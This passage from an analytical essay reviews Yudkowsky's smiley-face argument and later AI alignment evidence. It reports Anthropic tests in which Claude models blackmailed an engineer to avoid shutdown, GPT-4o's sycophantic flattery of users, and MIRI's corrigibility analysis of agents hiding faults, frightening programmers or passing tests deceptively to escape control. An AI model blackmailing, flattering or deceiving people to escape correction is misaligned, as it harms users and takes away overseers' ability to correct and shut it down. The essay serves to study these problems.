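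The argument for fragility is the least secure part. Leaving consciousness out of an AI's goal would be a disaster, but leaving out a taste for adventure might only make the future duller, and Arbital gives no way to estimate how much of the missing information would be of each kind. In a comment under the entry, a reader questions whether complexity makes a practical difference. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only diamonds, the reader argues, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one definition of a diamond. The reply is that it matters whether even simple goals are difficult. If people can't even get an AI to paint all the cars pink without its filling galaxies with pink cars, then limiting it to modest tasks doesn't avoid the problem.

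### Does rewarding smiles produce a love of smiles?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, questioned a different step in 2022. He imagined someone who watches an AI through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its activities make them smile. People often expect the AI to end up paralysing the watcher's face into a smile. Turner called this speculative. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the AI might acquire habits, such as telling a joke when somebody is near, and never value smiles themselves. He still thought something would probably go wrong, though perhaps not horribly.

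John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that training favours compact solutions. If a solution needs only a few of a network's adjustable numbers, the rest can vary freely, so there are more such networks for training to find. A general problem-solver with a few simple goals needs far fewer of these numbers than a separate habit for every situation. Wentworth agreed that the goals needn't be smiles or button presses, since they could be anything compact that correlated with reward in training. Turner answered that working everything out afresh from a fixed goal wastes time, and that humans, the only available example of general intelligence, don't do it.

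The maze experiments fit part of each view. The agents' choices were orderly enough for a few numbers to summarise them, as Wentworth would expect, but the agents pursued shapes and colours that had coincided with reward, which fits Turner's view. Nobody knows how much of this applies to a general intelligence as well as to agents in small mazes.

Turner's objection applies to Hibbard's machines, which learn by reinforcement, but not to an agent like Clipper, whose planner uses a scoring rule directly. For Hibbard's machines, the smiley faces are one of many possible outcomes, so Yudkowsky's example is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

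### Learning values from behaviour and from text

Stuart Russell's answer for Edge offers inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative to labelled examples. In this method, a machine watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee at that hour, without starting to want coffee itself. Russell admits that this will be hard in practice, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values vary from place to place.

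He gives five reasons for optimism. People have left a huge record of what they have done and what others thought about it. Machines can share what they learn about values. Companies have a strong economic incentive to solve the problem. Learning values seems no harder in itself than learning how the rest of the world works. And a risk-averse machine that began with very broad ideas of what people might want would ask people many questions before doing anything serious.

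The fourth reason is the most doubtful from Yudkowsky's point of view, since knowing what people value is not the same as being motivated by it. Arbital adds that learning facts has a simple core, roughly, preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, while values have no such core to carry over to new problems. Russell's fifth reason is a much better answer to the smiley-face problem. An AI that was unsure whether a molecular face counted as a smile would ask before making any. But this works only if the AI considers the right answer among its possibilities and is still asking when it acquires new powers.

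Language models then learned a great deal about human values from text. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should have changed some minds at MIRI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered ethical questions sensibly and mostly did what people meant. Barnett's argument was about value identification, the task of picking out good outcomes precisely enough for an AI to pursue them. MIRI had treated this task as difficult, but people could now ask a model whether an outcome was good and get roughly the answer an average person would give. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

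Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting human judgements into a superintelligence's preferences, and that their complexity made this harder because there was more to get in. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting those judgements. Barnett answered that this missed his point, because he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

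Barnett has the better case on the history. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant the problem of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data could fully mark out. GPT-4 conveyed these boundaries far better than the essay would lead a reader to expect. It is less clear whether this makes a superintelligence safer. If engineers built a powerful AI to seek whatever GPT-4 called good, GPT-4's approval would become a proxy for goodness, and the AI would have a reason to look for outcomes that GPT-4 rated highly by mistake.

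### Two cases from language models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave the cause as too much focus on short-term feedback.

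OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, completing the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Like the essay's scenario, the GPT-4o case involved a proxy, with a thumbs-up standing in for a helpful answer much as a smile does for happiness. In both, the early results seemed to validate the method. One reason in GPT-4o's case is that the trial with users also measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI was checking the proxy against itself. Unlike the AI in the essay, though, GPT-4o had gained no new powers. OpenAI had changed the training, people noticed within days, and the model did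 nothing to stop the company from undoing the change. The case is therefore good evidence that proxies mislead careful engineers, but almost no evidence about what happens when a system becomes much more capable than its overseers.

A more controlled case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that some of its models blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, and that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials. In the longer report *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of another model, Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its misbehaviour over three tests, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

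They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, it fell to 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material brought it to about 1 per cent. A different set of examples did equally well with a twenty-eighth of the text. In these, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples are quite unlike the tests. The model trained on this set also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

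Yudkowsky's argument would predict the weak result from the first set, because many dispositions fit a list of correct actions and the model didn't reliably learn the intended one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the tests, almost stopped blackmailing but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. The advice examples count against his argument, because a lesson taught in one setting carried over to a very different one. A likely reason is that Claude had already learned human moral ideas from an enormous amount of text, whereas the AI in the essay has only labelled smiles to learn from.

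Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. In Yudkowsky's story, the mistake shows when the AI gains new powers, but the tests offered Claude only new temptations.

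## Getting it right the first time, and the research meant to help

In the smiley-face story, the programmers discover their mistake when the AI is already too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky concludes that people may have to get a smarter-than-human AI right on their first attempt. He thinks this should produce "terrified screams" from anyone who knows the field, presumably because new software rarely works the first time.

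### Why there might be no second attempt

The essay doesn't argue for this claim, but two MIRI papers from about the same time give reasons for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that people can fix present-day AI by stopping it and changing its code, but a smarter machine might prevent this. If Clipper learned that its programmers had meant to build Gardener, it might resist correction, which would threaten its paperclips just as a shutdown would. It might even behave like Gardener until nobody could correct it.

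Tests might not expose the problem beforehand. Soares (2015) warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that programmers who leave something important out of the training examples will probably leave it out of the tests too. An AI that knows its operators are watching and dislike its goals may also pass every test because that is its only way to get out into the world.

The claim also depends on a large jump in ability. If each AI were only slightly more capable than the last, one with bad goals would probably try something harmful and fail while people could still switch it off. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), cites the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that self-improving machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*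 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion but still wanted more research.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

If AI progress is gradual, researchers can use each system to prepare for the next. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, describes some safety researchers who hope to confirm or debunk the worst predictions by studying AI as it grows more powerful. They say they will support regulation if the predictions are confirmed.

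This plan works only if developers can spot bad goals early. Concealment takes skill, so a model's first attempts to deceive people would probably be clumsy enough to catch. But if developers respond by training away every deception they catch, the model may still deceive them in ways they can't detect.

Even with gradual progress, people will at some point run the first system that could overpower them. Small steps make that system much more like the ones they have already tested. But this is less reassuring if an AI's behaviour changes once it could overpower people, which is very hard to test safely.

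### When good people build it

Yudkowsky says it won't matter much whether nice or bad people build advanced AI first if even the nice ones don't know how to make it nice. That is true if the nice people build it anyway. But if they realize they don't know how to make it nice, they could wait, so intentions can matter before anyone solves the problem.

Soares warns that if early superintelligences do what their operators want, "a shockingly tiny group of people" could end up controlling the future. Solving the technical problem would therefore make the character of that group much more important.

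### MIRI's research agenda

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into reliable agent design, error tolerance and value specification. They looked for problems that almost any advanced AI would face, so that researchers could make progress without one to test. They also preferred problems that few others were studying and that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI.

Without tests to rely on, they aimed for reliable design, based on a theory that explained why a system should work in situations its programmers had never imagined. They took computer chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could do this, but programmers could use the idea to understand what their practical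 shortcuts were approximating.

General intelligence had no such theory, and the agenda lists several gaps:

- **World-models.** Programmers train an AI to make diamond, which they define by the arrangement of carbon atoms. The AI then adopts a better physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may no longer find any "carbon atoms" in its model, and so lose track of its goal.
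- **Decision theory.** An agent must choose whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning tells it to betray the copy, although the copy is bound to make the same choice and both would do better by cooperating.
- **Logical uncertainty.** An agent can know exactly how a machine works and still be unable to calculate what it will do. Ordinary probability theory assumes that it has already worked out all the consequences of what it knows.
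- **Reasoning about smarter successors.** An agent that builds a smarter one can't check its every move in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor wouldn't be smarter.

Soares and Fallenstein admitted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, and some of their work applies poorly to later AI. They imagined engineers designing an agent from parts they understood. Companies instead trained large networks that nobody fully understands, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares now describe AI as "grown, not crafted". The diamond problem could still arise in a trained system, but its developers can make much less use of a theory of ideal reasoning.

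### An off switch the agent leaves alone

If people can't count on getting an AI's goals right the first time, they need an AI that lets them try again. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

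They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious design gives the agent its normal goal $U_N$ unless somebody presses the button, and a goal of shutting down, $U_S$, if somebody does:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

Let *c* be the score for shutting down when told to. The other numbers in the table are invented.

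| Action | Score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected score if *c* = 2 | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Hide its faults | 9 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Frighten the programmers | 9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent hides its faults to avoid a shutdown when *c* is low, and frightens the programmers into pressing the button when *c* is high. Of the three values shown, only 10 makes the agent work normally. The paper suggests setting *c* this way, to the highest score the agent could get with the button unpressed, so that it gains nothing by steering towards either outcome. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that demonstrably met all their requirements.

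They also rejected some simpler fixes. Penalizing deception gives the agent a reason to look for tricks that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They doubted that uncertainty about goals, which Russell favours, would be enough. An AI told to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and investigate carefully, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

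### Asking about the gaps

MIRI's research on value specification was meant to address the problem of the smiley faces. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Soares's paper on value learning on 29 January, the same month as the Edge essay. The paper was the last of six major reports on the agenda. It studies inductive value learning, the method whose failure Yudkowsky describes. So MIRI regarded the smiley faces as a research problem and was looking for ways to make the method safe.

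In Soares's version of the smiley-face example, the AI builds cheap animatronic people that imitate happiness. He wants it to notice that none of its training examples distinguish real people from imitations, and to ask its operators about this before acting.

One way to find such gaps is to keep several rules that fit the data and look for cases they classify differently. "Smiling human" and "anything smile-shaped" give different answers for a molecular smiley face, so the AI would ask about it. But too many rules fit. In the earlier four-pixel example, the 64 remaining rules give conflicting labels for every unlabelled image. Soares sees the same difficulty. The AI he describes might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and ask whether people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

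Yudkowsky suggests studying how humans learn concepts from a few examples, or having the AI use a model of its operators to predict which questions matter to them. Language models have made the second idea far more practical, since even GPT-4 could predict that people care more about brains than breezes. The remaining difficulty is getting the AI to act on this knowledge correctly. If its goals depend on what its operators want, it may try to change the operators, a flaw Hibbard admitted in his own plan.

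MIRI kept working on the question. Taylor et al. (2016) put "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight topics in an agenda for machine learning.

### The Future of Life Institute's priorities

The priorities that Yudkowsky's essay mentions cover much more than value loading. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, more than 70 researchers had signed the letter accompanying the priorities by 11 January. They included Yudkowsky and Norvig, who doubted that intelligence was such a superpower.

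Russell and colleagues start with jobs, law, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divide the work of making AI reliable into four kinds. Verification is about whether engineers built the system right, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Security is about keeping intruders out, and control is about whether people can still fix a system they built wrong. Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dirt it picks up, so it empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again.

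The long-term part is closest to the essay. It recommends research on how learned concepts carry over to radically new situations, on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, and on corrigible systems. It also suggests building secure "containers" for AI whose goals people can't trust. Russell and colleagues argue that a modest investment is justified as long as the chance of human-level AI is big enough to insure against, as the chance of a house fire is. This is a more careful case for starting early than Yudkowsky's appeal to the "literally maximal importance" of the problem.

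### From value loading to alignment, and from research to policy

The name "value loading" gradually gave way to "alignment". Soares and Fallenstein had already called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, a definition that covers reliability as well as the choice of goals. Yudkowsky (2016) called the field "AI alignment" in notes for a talk at Stanford. Hoang (2018) still used the older term in *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem*, where it meant the task of robustly encoding moral values in AI systems, including YouTube's recommendation system.

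MIRI changed course several times. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption, which he had once held himself, was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In the essay, he uses Hume to correct the same error.

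From 2013 MIRI concentrated on the theory in its agenda, and from 2017 it concentrated on a new programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In its 2024 update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but after ChatGPT came out, the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. MIRI's objective then became to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

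A colleague named Lisa disagreed with the change, arguing in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run. A reader commented that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, which is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. This is a fair point, since MIRI's failed programme is better evidence about its own approach than about other people's.

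### The first try in the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for a worldwide ban on the first-try argument. They believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in MIRI, 2025). In 2015 Yudkowsky wanted people to start research so that the first attempt might succeed, but he and Soares now want governments to prevent the attempt by enforcing a ban like the treaties against nuclear proliferation.

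The Argument uses the example of an aeroplane to explain Yudkowsky and Soares's impatience. If a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it before asking the engineers to run tests. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could kill everyone and thinks it outrageous that companies are trying to build one, but finds that the two barely defend their assumption that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Waiting would be foolish if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, and the reviewer calls this the weakest part of their argument.

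The reviewer also notes that developers have trained AI to do some things reliably, such as adding two and two, but is unsure whether they could shape its wants well enough to keep people safe. These are serious objections to the book's certainty. They give less reason to think that waiting is safe, because someone who doubts an overnight jump still has to say which warning would be clear enough to make companies stop.

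### What tests could show by 2026

Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that AI was too weak to show most of the difficulties he foresaw, so nobody could test a solution. By 2026 some of them had appeared. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Corrigibility* had warned that capable agents might resist shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues could then try several remedies and measure which worked best.

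This is the kind of early warning that Yudkowsky thought was unavailable, because the researchers could watch a bad tendency grow in a model that people still controlled. It also suggests that more training of the same kind won't remove the tendency. Developers would have to correct it another way, and the experiment doesn't show how well safety training does that.

A correction may also work in fewer situations than it seems to. Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice examples that worked so well for Kutasov and colleagues may therefore be an exception. If most corrections are narrow, developers will need many rounds of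 testing and training, and they can do that only while the mistakes are survivable.

They would also need time for those rounds. In autumn 2026 MIRI noted a series of rogue AI incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. So some people in the industry are willing to consider slowing down before a disaster, although calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.
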